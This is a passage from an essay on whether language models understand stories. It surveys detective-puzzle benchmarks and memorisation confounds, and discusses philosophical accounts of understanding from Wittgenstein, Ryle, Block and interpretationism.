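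Two later studies used the same puzzles. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on inferring explanations, tested eleven models and let them output only the number of the chosen suspect. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the group, did best with 42.9%, slightly below the average visitor to the website. This test is close to Sutskever's task if GPT-5.4 did no hidden reasoning before answering. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models 50 of the puzzles, with three attempts at each. The best model chose the right suspect 73.3% of the time.

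| Solver | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24% |
| GPT-4, answering at once | 27% |
| GPT-4, after writing out its reasoning | 38% |
| GPT-5.4, giving only a number | 42.9% |
| Average visitor, first attempt | 47% |
| Best language model in the 2026 test on 50 puzzles | 73.3% |
| Ten best human solvers | 80–90% |

The 73.3% comes from a small sample and could be off by six points or more in either direction, but it is clearly above the human average. The instructions may have raised the score. At least one prompt in *AbductionBench* included a warning that the obvious reading of these puzzles is usually wrong, which encourages the model to pass over whoever looks guilty. Wagner and colleagues suspected that a similar hint had helped the guesser in their experiments.

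*AbductionBench* also includes Jev, a commercial decision system that picks an option without generating text. Jev chose the right cause for short everyday events 88.0% of the time, about as well as the best language models, but got only 36.0% on the detective puzzles. A system can evidently be good at recognising a plausible explanation for a sentence or two but poor at weighing many clues from a longer story, so high scores on short common-sense tests are a weak guide to how well a model will solve mysteries.

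The main doubt about the later scores is that the models may have memorized the answers. The puzzles and their solutions have been on a public website for years, so they could have been in the training data.

### Remembered solutions

Memorising a solution lowers a model's log loss just as well as working it out does. A famous mystery appears in the training text many times, along with reviews, study guides and forum posts that discuss the ending. A model that has absorbed these can name the culprit without examining any evidence, just as most people can say who killed Julius Caesar. When a model solves an old and popular mystery, memory is therefore a serious alternative to the explanation that it followed the clues, and a success that memory explains does not support the detective-novel argument.

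*WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) describes a test based directly on an idea from Sutskever's conversation with Huang. A model reads an out-of-copyright mystery novel or short story, by writers including Agatha Christie and Arthur Conan Doyle, and names the culprit. Gupta thought the models had probably trained on the stories and on commentary about them, so Gupta prepared several versions of each. One kept the original names, another swapped all the characters' names, and the others used names from the Harry Potter books, Hollywood stars or Bollywood stars. Gupta ran each combination of story, names and instructions ten times and scored the most frequent answer. GPT-4 Turbo was right 83.5% of the time, GPT-4o 82.7% and the smaller GPT-4o mini 74.1%. The study had no human comparison group.

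These scores look much better than GPT-4's 38% on the short puzzles, but the task was probably much easier. Gupta gives no indication that the text stopped before the solution, and the sample extracts include the revelation, such as the scene in Conan Doyle's "A Case of Identity" where Sherlock Holmes locks the door and tells Mr Windibank that he has caught the man. A model given the whole story only has to find the passage where the detective explains everything. That takes some reading, and GPT-4o mini did much worse at it as the stories got longer, but it is a different task from predicting a name that the text has not yet revealed.

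Gupta's abstract and results section also disagree about the famous names. According to the abstract, accuracy falls with certain substitutions, particularly widely recognised names. According to the results section, accuracy was highest on the original texts, dropped noticeably when all the names were swapped, and was better with the famous names than with the swapped ones, possibly because the models knew the famous names well. If the results section is right, another possible reason is that when characters in the same story exchange names, the culprit's name that a model remembers is still in the text but now belongs to someone innocent. Replacing the whole cast with Harry Potter characters removes the remembered name, so it can't mislead the model in this way.

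Leelawat and Griffin (2026) report in *Watson & Holmes* that GPT-4o's score dropped by 1 to 3 percentage points when names were changed, and they take the drop as a sign that the model had seen the stories before. But if the text included the revelation, such a small drop is hard to interpret, because even a model with no memory of the story could find the culprit's new name there.

Renaming has a further weakness, because it leaves the plot unchanged. Suppose the cup story had been famous for a century, and an editor changed the secretary's name from Cora to Emma. A model that had stored only "the thief is Cora" would fail, but one that had stored "the secretary did it" would still pass. Moving the alibi would expose both models, because in version two the secretary was at the piano and the thief is someone else. None of the mystery collections described here yet includes a test of that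 kind. The other way to exclude a remembered solution is to use stories that no model could have trained on.

### Unpublished cases, one location at a time

Leelawat and Griffin used a detective board game whose case texts come on printed cards and are not distributed online. Each case opens with an introduction of about 600 words and a list of questions. The solver then chooses a place to visit, reads its card, answers all the questions again, and repeats this until no places are left. The eleven cases averaged 2,900 words and had 37 questions in total.

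The questions are open-ended, so lucky guesses are much rarer than they would be with a list of suspects. One from the game's introductory case is "How exactly did John Bont die?" The dead man has foam around his mouth, a puncture wound in his chest and a small red stain on his shirt. Someone has recently bought strychnine and a medical kit. Strychnine tastes too bitter for anyone to swallow unawares, so the killer must have injected it. Answering only "poison" earns partial credit.

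GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 3, using a marking guide it had written from the questions, the game's official answers and some graded examples. To check its grading, Leelawat and Griffin wrote a set of sample answers and had five people grade them independently. The five people gave the same grade 88.6% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them 87.4% of the time. This is reassuring about the grading in general, but it does not rule out a bias towards answers written by language models, because people wrote the sample answers and GPT-4.1 was also one of the models being tested.

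Five computer science undergraduates at University College London served as the human baseline. They took about an hour per case and were paid by the hour, and whoever scored highest on a case received double pay. The overall score is the average of the score at the end of a case and the average score over all its stages, the latter of which rewards getting the answer early.

| Solver | Average over all stages | End of case | Overall |
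|---|---|---|---|
| Average student | 1.02 | 1.83 | 1.43 |
| Best student | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.45 |
| GPT-5 | 1.79 | 2.41 | 2.10 |

Leelawat and Griffin conclude that AI models rose from the lower quartile of the human group to about the top 5% over nine months of 2025. They attribute roughly half of the rise to steady improvement from one release to the next, and the other half to the arrival of models trained to reason before they answer. The "top 5%" is an estimate, because the human group was only five students, all from one department. GPT-5 beat all five, and a bell curve fitted to their scores put it at the 98th percentile. Allowing for the small numbers of students and questions, the researchers are 95% confident that it lies between the 86th and the 100th.

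Once all the evidence was in, the best student was almost level with GPT-5, whose lead had come mostly from the earlier stages. GPT-5 was ahead of the average student even after the introduction alone. Leelawat and Griffin looked at its early answers and describe them as bold leaps supported by several slight clues that people easily miss. This may be right, but familiarity with the genre could also explain the early lead. They also found that this lead was larger on questions that needed more induction, which they define as generalising from repeated past observations. Someone who has read many Victorian detective stories and knows how they usually turn out is generalising in this way. The texts were unpublished, so GPT-5 could not have remembered their endings, but the experiment did not change any clues to test whether its answers depended on the clues or on knowledge of the genre.

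The advantage of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 over the students shrank as the cases got longer, even though the longest had only about 4,000 words, far fewer than either model can take in. Del and Fishel had found no link between length and success, but their puzzles were shorter and the models they tested were mostly guessing. With only eleven cases, something else about the longer ones could explain the smaller advantage. If length is the cause, it matters for the original thought experiment, because a novel is about twenty times as long as the longest case.

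Giving a model evidence in stages also shows whether it changes its answer. Salimi and colleagues tested this in *AbductionBench* with cyberattacks instead of mysteries. The model received evidence about an attacker in four to six stages and, after each one, answered which group was responsible. It named the same group every time in 78.5% of 400 trials. It went from a wrong first answer to a right final one in only seven trials, and from right to wrong in two.

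The set-up may have encouraged the model to stick to its earlier answers, because they remained in its input throughout. In the board-game experiment, the model received each question without its previous answers, and scores generally rose as evidence was added. The tasks and models differed too much for a firm comparison. Another possible explanation is that the models had too little background knowledge of the hacker groups for more evidence to help.

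### Choosing the sentences that count as evidence

A correct name does not show which clues, if any, led a model to it, so *WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026) asked models to identify the evidence as well as the culprits. It used two original Chinese mysteries of 120 and 134 numbered sentences. Each model read the whole story without its solution, then selected the sentences it considered key clues, up to 12 in the first story and 20 in the second. It was also asked to select everyone who had taken part in the killing, without being told that the right number was three. The stories' creators had chosen the key sentences while planning the plots, before disguising them in the telling. Six models attempted the first story and eight the second, five times each, and 67 of the 70 attempts produced scorable answers.

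The models that found the most clues were not always the best at naming the culprits. On the first story, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the most key sentences, an average of 3.4 out of 12, but named an average of only 0.8 of the three culprits. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked out the fewest key sentences, an average of 2.2, but named the most culprits, an average of 1.6, and accused no innocent people. In one attempt at the second story, Kimi K3 found ten of the 20 key sentences, more than any other attempt, but named five people, all of them innocent.

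Nearly every model made the same mistake on the second story. In 31 of the 37 scorable attempts, the model accused the same three innocent characters, sometimes along with others. One of the three was Jia Changgeng, whom the author had made look suspicious. Models cited a sentence that incriminates him 25 times, but never cited the neighbouring sentence that gives him an alibi. This is like quoting the gossip about Ada in the cup story and leaving out the piano, although his alibi is weaker than hers because it covers him only "most of the time".

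A subtler clue concerns Geng Baishun, who limps on his left leg after a fight and walks with a crutch under his left arm. People normally hold a single crutch on the side opposite the injury, and his is on the wrong side because he is faking. Models cited the sentence about the crutch in six attempts, and in all six they named him and one of his accomplices. Only nine of the other 31 attempts named any real participant. Noticing the clue may have led the models to the answer, but they submitted their clues and suspects together, so they could also have suspected him first and then looked for evidence against him.

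Zou and Xu describe the work as a pilot, and some of the errors may not be failures of reasoning. In the first story, the narrator unknowingly helps to cause the death. Zou and Xu count the narrator as a participant. No model did, but some described the narrator's role correctly and one called the narrator an innocent tool, so the disagreement is about the meaning of "participant". In all 37 attempts at the second story, the model chose a sentence describing the dead man hanging from a tree with only his own footprints leading up to it. It received no credit for this because Zou and Xu regard the sentence as the puzzle, not as a clue to its solution.

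The most serious gap is the lack of a human comparison. Thousands of people have played the two stories as online games, but Zou and Xu have not yet prepared those records for analysis. If most players also accused Jia Changgeng, the result mainly reflects the author's skill. Zou and Xu also plan to alter key evidence so that the answer changes, which would create a minimal pair on the scale of a whole story.

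### What a written explanation is worth

Most recent models can explain how they identified the culprit, but the explanation may not describe how they reached the answer. A model generates its explanation one token at a time, like any other continuation, and the calculation behind each token does not appear in the text. Pierre-Normand's defence of the detective-novel argument depends heavily on such explanations. If a model writes that Ada was at the piano and so could not have taken the cup, it has shown that it can connect her alibi with her innocence. But it may have favoured "Cora" from the start because she is the quiet one, and then found facts that fit, as people also do.

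In the appendix to *AbductionBench*, Salimi and colleagues reproduce a puzzle about the theft of an autographed base from a school's display case. GPT-5.6-Luna answered it twice and both times correctly accused Mary Thornton, who had borrowed the keys and was wearing a sweater big enough to hide the base. One answer named her in the first sentence and then listed the evidence, while the other listed the evidence first. The evidence-first answer reads more like detective work, but nothing suggests that the model worked it out differently.

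In another example, the explanation seems to contradict a correct answer. A blowgun dart has killed a dancer called Nathaniel, and the suspects are Homer, who owns several blowguns, and Clara, a skilled darts player whose necklace Nathaniel had apparently stolen. Gemini-3.8-Flash made the case against Homer in its first three steps and against Clara in the next two. It then went back to Homer, but abruptly answered "Clara", which was right. Salimi and colleagues present this as a muddled argument that happened to end in the correct name, and point out that the last step doesn't mention Clara.

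Their verdict seems too harsh, though the model's argument is untidy and wastes effort on whether Homer is a janitor or a financial adviser, since the story calls him both. In its last step, the model wrote that nothing places Homer at the scene, whereas a witness had seen Clara near the studio just before the murder. That is a good reason to choose Clara. But the model didn't write how this led to its answer, so a reader can't tell whether it made the connection without writing it down or got lucky with one of two names.

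A model can also identify the right suspect in its explanation and then give the wrong answer. In a puzzle about a man stabbed in a department store fitting room, GPT-5.6-Luna's explanation included the facts that the victim was alive at 10:36, that Justin Tanner went into the fitting room at 10:45 and that he left the department at 11:04. It identified Tanner, who was the murderer, as a likely suspect, but the model's final answer was Ed Puckett, who had left the fitting room before 10:36. Someone who saw only that answer would think that the model had understood nothing, although its explanation suggests that it had practically solved the case.

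Explanations are still evidence, partly because they can affect the answer. GPT-4's score on the same puzzles rose from 27% to 38% when it wrote out its reasoning. It rose to 83% when the model was given the author's explanation, so the model's choice depended on the content of the preceding text. But when Leelawat and Griffin asked GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to discuss a case before answering, the models' scores changed no more than chance would explain.

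Salimi and colleagues used a language model to analyse the reasoning that three other models wrote for a wide range of tasks, including mysteries. Reasoning that ended in a correct answer used 72% of the facts supplied, against 61% for reasoning that ended in a wrong one, and it compared the candidate explanations more thoroughly. Whether the reasoning started from the evidence or from a conclusion made almost no difference. The researchers checked only samples of the analysing model's judgments, so the exact figures are uncertain. They also say that their findings describe what the models wrote, not the computation behind it.

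The best check on a model's explanation is a minimal pair, two versions of the story that differ only in the clue the explanation cites. If a model says it ruled out Ada because of the piano but names the same culprit when the piano clue is changed, the piano was not the reason, even if the explanation reads well.

### Readers who understand but guess wrong

On the 5 Minute Mystery website, people choose the wrong answer in more than half of first attempts. The site's guidelines ask for stories that children of about eleven to fourteen can read, so most of these people probably understood what they had read. They could presumably say what the crime was, who the suspects were and why each of them might have done it. To solve the puzzle, they also had to notice a detail the author had tried to make them overlook, and see what followed from it. Someone who misses the point of the crutch but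 sees it immediately when a friend explains it already understood the story well enough to follow the explanation.

A model that names the wrong culprit may therefore have understood the story as well as an ordinary reader does. This is consistent with the detective-novel argument, which claims only that reliable success requires understanding. A higher score also need not mean deeper understanding. GPT-5 did better than the best of the five students, but largely by giving good answers before most of the evidence was available, when a careful reader might prefer to wait.

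The story about the dancer comes from a collection called MuSR, which gives two suspects for each murder. *Wiring the 'Why'* reports an average human score of 92.1% on these stories. In its own tests, where the models could output only a number, GPT-4o scored 68.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 60.8%, while guessing would score about 50%. Because people rarely get these stories wrong, failing on them is better evidence that a model lacks something than failing on a puzzle that defeats most people. The models may lack the ability to combine the clues without writing anything down, since the human readers were free to think before they answered.

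## Understanding as being able to go on

Readers who accuse the wrong suspect may still understand a story well enough to follow the solution. This suggests that understanding a story is a matter of what a reader can do with it. On the simplest version of this view, understanding something means being able to do the right things across an open range of cases, including new ones. Someone who understands addition can add two numbers they have never added before, and someone who understands the cup story can answer a new question about it. The definition leaves out what goes on inside the person or machine, so it applies to both in the same way.

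### The pupil who learns a series

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil learning to write the numbers from 0 to 9. The pupil may make mistakes at random, or may make the same kind of mistake every time, for example by copying 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. We tend to call random mistakes slips and systematic ones misunderstandings, though there is no sharp line between them. Suppose the pupil improves and continues the series correctly to 100. Wittgenstein asks how far he must get before we can say that he has mastered the system, and answers that nobody can state a limit. He thinks the words "know" and "understand" are closely related to "can" and "is able to".

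Yet understanding often seems to arrive all at once. Someone watches another person write the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly says "Now I can go on!" They may have thought of a formula (the nth number is n² + n − 1) or noticed that the gaps are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Somebody else just recognises the series and writes 41. Any of these can happen without the others, so understanding doesn't consist in any one of them, and a person can also think of the formula without knowing how to use it. Wittgenstein concludes that understanding is not a mental process in the way that hearing a tune is. Whether "Now I can go on" is true depends on the circumstances, such as whether the person has learnt algebra.

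Wittgenstein then looks at reading aloud, which he treats as turning print into speech. *§156* (2013), a blog commentary, explains that he leaves out comprehension because an example meant to clarify understanding cannot take it for granted. A beginner gets a few words right, some by luck and some from memory, and gradually becomes a reader. Nobody can say which was the first word he really read, because "reading" describes a change in his behaviour as a whole. According to *Wittgenstein Wednesdays Session 5* (2015), on the Christian Humanist site, Wittgenstein rejects the idea that better brain science would settle such questions. Feelings do not settle them either, since a drug might make someone reading an unfamiliar page feel that the words come from memory.

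In *Wittgenstein and His Legacy*, Severin Schroeder calls the picture Wittgenstein opposed the "inner-object model". Wittgenstein can accept that a lot happens in the head of someone who understands, while denying that "understand" names any of it. If he is right, looking at a network's internal states could not by itself show that it understands. Asking at which training step a model first understood a story may also be like asking for the first word the beginner really read.

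### Any run of correct steps fits many rules

Later the pupil learns to add two each time, and makes no mistakes up to 1000. Then he writes 1004, 1008, 1012, a case Ginsborg discusses in *Wittgenstein on Going On*. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. It is as if he had understood the instruction as "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4", and everything he wrote before 1000 fits that rule as well as the ordinary one.

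The problem is general. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the rule 2n, but they also fit

2n + k(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

for any value of k, because the added part is zero for the first four numbers. For the fifth it is 24k, so the series continues with 10 if k is 0 and with 34 if k is 1. A suitable k makes the next number anything one likes. However many correct steps the pupil writes, someone can construct a rule in this way that fits all of them and then departs from what the teacher meant.

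Tests on language models have the same gap. A model that names the right thief in both versions of the cup story may be eliminating the suspects who have alibis, or it may be following the rule "choose whoever was alone", which also gives Cora in version one and Ada in version two. A third version, in which the person alone spent the hour locked in the cellar, would distinguish the two because the "alone" rule would give the wrong answer, but some other rule would fit all three versions.

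We rarely worry about this with people, because they tend to go on in similar ways after similar teaching. Hardly anyone finds it natural to start adding four at 1000. Wittgenstein compares a pupil who does to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. Such pupils are rare, so a teacher can learn a lot from a short test. A language model learns very differently from a child, so the same test may reveal less about it.

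Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, distinguished habits from intelligent capacities in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A habit, in his sense, produces the same performance each time, like a soldier's arms drill. A person using an intelligent capacity varies the performance with the circumstances and corrects it along the way, like a mountaineer who tests each foothold on icy rocks. A single success is not enough to tell which produced it. To find out whether a bull's-eye was luck or skill, Ryle would look at the marksman's other shots, his explanations, and the advice he gives his neighbour. Likewise, once a language model has named a culprit, having it do different things with the same story can reveal more about whether it understands than having it name more culprits.

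In *From Calculus to Language Game*, Christoph Durt similarly distinguishes rigid rule-following, which requires no understanding, from creative rule-following, which requires it. He thinks a machine would have to replicate or simulate the creative kind to participate fully in open-ended conversation.

### Beliefs as good explanations of behaviour

Interpretationism, a theory associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, also starts from behaviour. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply the theory to language models. In their account, a good explanation makes accurate predictions that cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to work out. It is easy to say that an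 apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, but this has no predictive power, since the fall is our only evidence of when the apple wants to fall. Saying that a person wants coffee lets us predict much more, for instance that they will not want another cup after drinking several.

A full explanation of a language model's output, in terms of its training text and billions of adjustable values, would be accurate but far too complicated to use. Lederman and Mahowald give the example of a model that reads that Lu is a professor of French history and then writes that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. We can easily predict most of this by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor. In the cup story, supposing that a model believes Ada was at the piano would let us predict the name it gives, its answer when asked whether Ada could have been in the study, and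 the lines it writes for her when the inspector questions her.

If those answers contradicted each other, the hypothesis would lose its value. Lederman and Mahowald allow some inconsistency, because people also make speech errors and invent memories, but they say that a model whose answers were radically inconsistent on every subject would have no beliefs. They offer this as a case that interpretationists may accept, and they make no claims about consciousness or intelligence. Understanding a story also takes more than having beliefs about it, since a reader could believe every sentence of the cup story and never connect the alibis.

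### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block argued in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) that no pattern of behaviour is enough for intelligence. He imagines programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour of typing and storing the whole list in a machine. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies are as sensible as the programmers could make them, but Block thinks the machine is about as intelligent as a toaster.

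Such a table would continue the cup story correctly. One entry pairs the text of version one with "Cora", another pairs version two with "Ada", and others hold the answers to every follow-up question. But the machine never compares the two versions or connects the piano with the theft. If someone swapped the two names in the table, every other answer would stay the same.

Interpretationists have trouble explaining why Block's machine has no beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald deny that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly reflected users' statements back at them, had beliefs, because the hypothesis that it was a lookup table is more accurate and predicts its various mistakes. Block's machine makes no such mistakes, and nobody could search its table by hand to predict its next reply. The hypothesis that it has beliefs would therefore do well on accuracy, power and ease of use.

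The usual reply is that such a table could not exist. The training loss formula given earlier put the irreducible unpredictability of text at 1.61 per token, equivalent to choosing among about five equally likely tokens at every step (e^1.61 ≈ 5.0). The cup story is roughly 120 tokens long, so a text of that length could continue in about 5^120, or 10^84, ways, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A model with a trillion (10^12) adjustable values cannot have a separate entry for each text, so if it responds well to a wide range of new ones, it must be using something they have in common. It may still be using a shortcut, because a rule like "choose whoever was alone" takes up very little space.

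Block anticipated this reply. His machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking the idea that intelligence is nothing more than a capacity to respond sensibly. The argument seems to succeed against that idea, and it counts equally against the claim that naming the culprit logically requires understanding. It is much weaker against the claim that success is evidence of understanding, because no real system that passes a wide enough test can work the way Block's machine does. Durt similarly objects that Searle, in his Chinese room argument, assumes a rule book that can produce perfect conversation but doesn't make clear how such a book is possible. Someone who shares Block's intuition can also keep the ability view and add a condition on how the answers are produced, which would make the internal mechanisms relevant after all.

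### What a reader can do besides naming the thief

A reader who understands the cup story can do more than name the culprit. In "Understanding Why" (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills lists six things that someone who understands why something is so can do, at least to some extent. They apply easily to the mystery.

| Ability | In the cup story |
|---|---|
| Follow another person's explanation | See that the piano clears Ada when a friend points it out |
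| Explain it in one's own words | Say that Cora is the only person in the house without an alibi |
| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Infer from the glass and the alibis that Cora did it |
| Draw a similar conclusion from similar reasons | Infer that Ada did it when Cora was at the piano |
| Given the conclusion, supply the reasons | On learning that Cora did it, pick out the glass and the alibis |
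| Given a similar conclusion, supply similar reasons | On learning that Ada did it in version two, cite Cora's alibi and not Ada's debt |

The list distinguishes understanding a solution from having heard it. Someone who has heard that Cora did it because the others have alibis knows why she is the culprit, but may not be able to say what would follow if the alibis were different. In version one, a bare name as the answer tests only whether a system can draw the conclusion from the reasons. Version two adds a similar case. Del and Fishel came close to testing whether GPT-4 could follow another person's explanation when they gave it the story authors' solutions. With these, it usually picked the right suspect.

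Other abilities depend on the same facts. The question "What if Cora had been at the piano?" has two good answers. If she was there instead of Ada, Ada is the thief. If they were both there, no suspect is left, and a careful reader will suspect a false alibi or a mistake about the time. If a later sentence said that Ada had spent the hour alone by the lake, the reader should notice that she was supposed to be at the piano. In a retelling from Ada's point of view, she should know that she is innocent, but not where Cora was unless somebody has told her. A system that worked out the thief's name from the facts should manage most of these tasks, and a system that fails every one probably got the name some other way.

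### Finding a planted contradiction

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested whether models detect when a story contradicts itself. They had a language model divide a story into three acts, list facts from the first act and rewrite the whole story with one of those facts reversed. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so that later events contradicted the opening. Human checkers accepted about 70% of the results. The final test has 207 of these stories and 207 unaltered ones. The stories include fairy tales, myths and legends, and average 731 words. The task is to identify whether each story contains a contradiction. A stricter version also requires picking out a sentence on each side of the contradiction.

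On a sample of 50 stories, nine English students made the right decision 76% of the time and scored 0.68 out of 1 on the stricter task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, scored 76% and 0.67, and GPT-4o scored 64% and 0.58. Always answering "no error" would score 50% and 0.50. A program that compared the sentences two at a time did almost no better than chance at the decision and scored 0.04 on the stricter task, because sentences that conflict in isolation often fit together in the story. On a separate set of fairy tales averaging 2,703 words, the best model was right only 61% of the time. More reasoning before answering mostly helped little or not at all.

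The students usually went wrong by overlooking a detail, while the models often saw contradictions that were not there. They treated a bluff as inconsistent behaviour and magic in a fairy tale as a mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected when a character who had refused to try any suit more than once tried several suits. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a similar tendency in six models, which were much better at detecting mistakes in definitions than at recognising correct definitions. A tendency to find fault helps a model catch planted errors, but a reader who knows what a bluff is should not mistake one for a plot hole.

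Ahuja and colleagues also used their best detector on stories that models had written. It reported contradictions in 31% of a set of original fairy tales and in at least 45% of each model's summaries of them. For modern retellings of other tales, the rate rose from 14% in the originals to between 27% and 53%. Many of the contradictions reported in the originals were presumably false alarms, so the increases are more informative than the rates. In one story, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he chases a prince. A model's summary left out the waking, so the dragon chased the prince while still asleep. Every sentence of such a summary can be fluent and plausible even though the story as a whole makes no sense.

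These models are from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. But progress was not immediate. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (December 2025) used the same kind of test to train models that initially scored only slightly above 50%.

### Defining a concept and using it

The odd pupil raises the question of why a short test ever shows that someone has understood. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, answer that people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. In their notation, an interpretation f of a concept labels every possible example as valid or invalid, f\* is the correct interpretation,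 and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if it is a smallest set for which

f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S ⇒ f = f\*

In other words, no person who answers all of S correctly has the concept wrong. But a model's interpretation may lie outside F_h, and the model can then answer all of S correctly and still have the concept wrong, just as the pupil passes every test below 1000. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the false-fronted villages of Russian legend.

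Their experiment used definitions as keystones. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples, producing new ones that met certain conditions, and editing examples to make them fit a concept or stop fitting it. The "potemkin rates", which measure failure at these tasks, averaged 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for producing and editing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained how an ABAB rhyme scheme works, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme.

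A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticizes the researchers for doubling their error rates, and halves all of them to compensate. Halving is right for classifying, where the researchers scaled the rate so that random guessing would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of the answers were wrong. But the researchers did not scale the rates for producing and editing, so the models failed at about 40% of those tasks.

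The post's better point is that people also memorise definitions for exams without being able to apply them. Ryle would have agreed, since he thought that knowing the rules of chess by heart is different from knowing how to play. Wittgenstein remarked that a formula can come to mind in someone who cannot use it, which also counts against treating a definition as a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues tried stricter keystones that included several correct classifications as well as the definition, and models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions. But they had no human comparison group for the tasks, and relied on examples of mistakes that they thought no one who understood the concept would make.

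In another of their tests, which does not depend on a comparison with people, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged, in a separate conversation, whether it was an example. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about 32% of the time, and those of o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, less than 2%. But a model can evidently be consistent in this way and still grade its own work poorly. When the models made up questions and graded their own answers to them, 33% of o3-mini's grades were wrong, compared with 23% of GPT-4o's.

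### Getting easy questions right every time

Newer models answer most simple questions correctly, but not always reliably. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that should be easy for people, in 136 groups of four variants. They kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during the writing. They asked 18 models each question six times. The five most reliable models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries. To count as reliable on a group, a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each. The same five models did this for 86% of the groups on average.

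Most of the errors have little to do with reading stories, because 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, such as by miscounting objects. On the text-only groups, the nine most reliable models scored between 83% and 97% by the strict measure. But in 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise, or solved the familiar version of a riddle and missed the detail the researchers had changed. A model that misses such a change would answer "Cora" to both versions of the cup story.

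Roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right on some tries. This resembles the difference between the pupil's systematic and random mistakes. Failing one variant was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others, and the strongest models solved at least one variant in nearly every group. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the ability but often use it inconsistently. That may be too generous, since one right answer in 16 attempts is weak evidence of an ability, especially when a question has few possible answers.

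### Partial understanding or none

Suppose a model explains the cup story well and gets both versions right, but does not notice that Ada was supposedly both at the piano and by the lake. Researchers disagree about how to describe such a system. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with "substantial functional understanding in bounded domains", but denies that they have human experiential understanding. The survey *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Yildirim and Paul's more limited notion of "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions. It also reports Goddu and colleagues' view that current models have no genuine beliefs or understanding.

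If understanding is an ability, it should come in degrees, as abilities usually do. A pupil who sometimes forgets to carry a digit still understands addition fairly well. But the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 makes us doubt that he was ever following the ordinary rule. A model's failure can likewise reveal a gap in its understanding, or show that its earlier right answers came from a shortcut. A percentage score does not distinguish these cases, so we have to find out why the model failed.

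*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes an example from a standard test of whether a child or a machine can keep track of other people's beliefs. In the test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and presumably expects chocolate. Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the label had misled them. Pi and colleagues (2025) found that many such errors disappeared when the text stated what the change implied, such as that people can see what is in a transparent bag. Although these errors look like memorised answers, in those cases the model could apparently keep track of a belief but had not worked out what the person could see.

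People would not meet a standard of perfect consistency either. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, volunteers got 91% of single answers right, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three of four volunteers could answer. If their mistakes fell at random, they would have about a 21% chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row. The true figure is probably higher, because mistakes tend to cluster on particular questions, but nobody asked the volunteers to repeat the test. Some of their mistakes also resemble the models'. Asked about a treaty that never existed, three of the four volunteers named a real one.

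We do not usually conclude from such mistakes that people fail to understand the question, partly because most people see the error when someone points it out and then avoid repeating it in similar cases. The pupil who reached 1004, by contrast, looks back at his numbers and still thinks he went on in the same way.

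## Understanding as having an inner model of the events

A system can answer every question in a test correctly and still be following a rule that fails on the next one, like the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000. Looking at how the system produces its answers can help show which rule it follows. Some people think this process also matters for its own sake, because a reader understands a story only if the right answers come from an internal account of what happened. Block's lookup table has no such account, which would explain why it seems not to understand the cup story even though it always names the right thief.

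The detective-novel argument relies on such an account twice, as the only means of using the clues and as what understanding consists in.

### What readers keep from a story

In the 1980s the linguist Teun van Dijk and the psychologist Walter Kintsch distinguished three things a reader can retain from a text: its exact wording, its stated content (which survives a paraphrase), and a situation model. This model is a mental record of who is where, when and why, and what they believe. In the cup story, readers are told that Ben was in the village with the constable. Their situation model also includes the fact that he was out of reach of the study, which they have to infer. Rolf Zwaan and Gabriel Radvansky later argued that readers keep such models up to date on time, place, characters, causes and goals.

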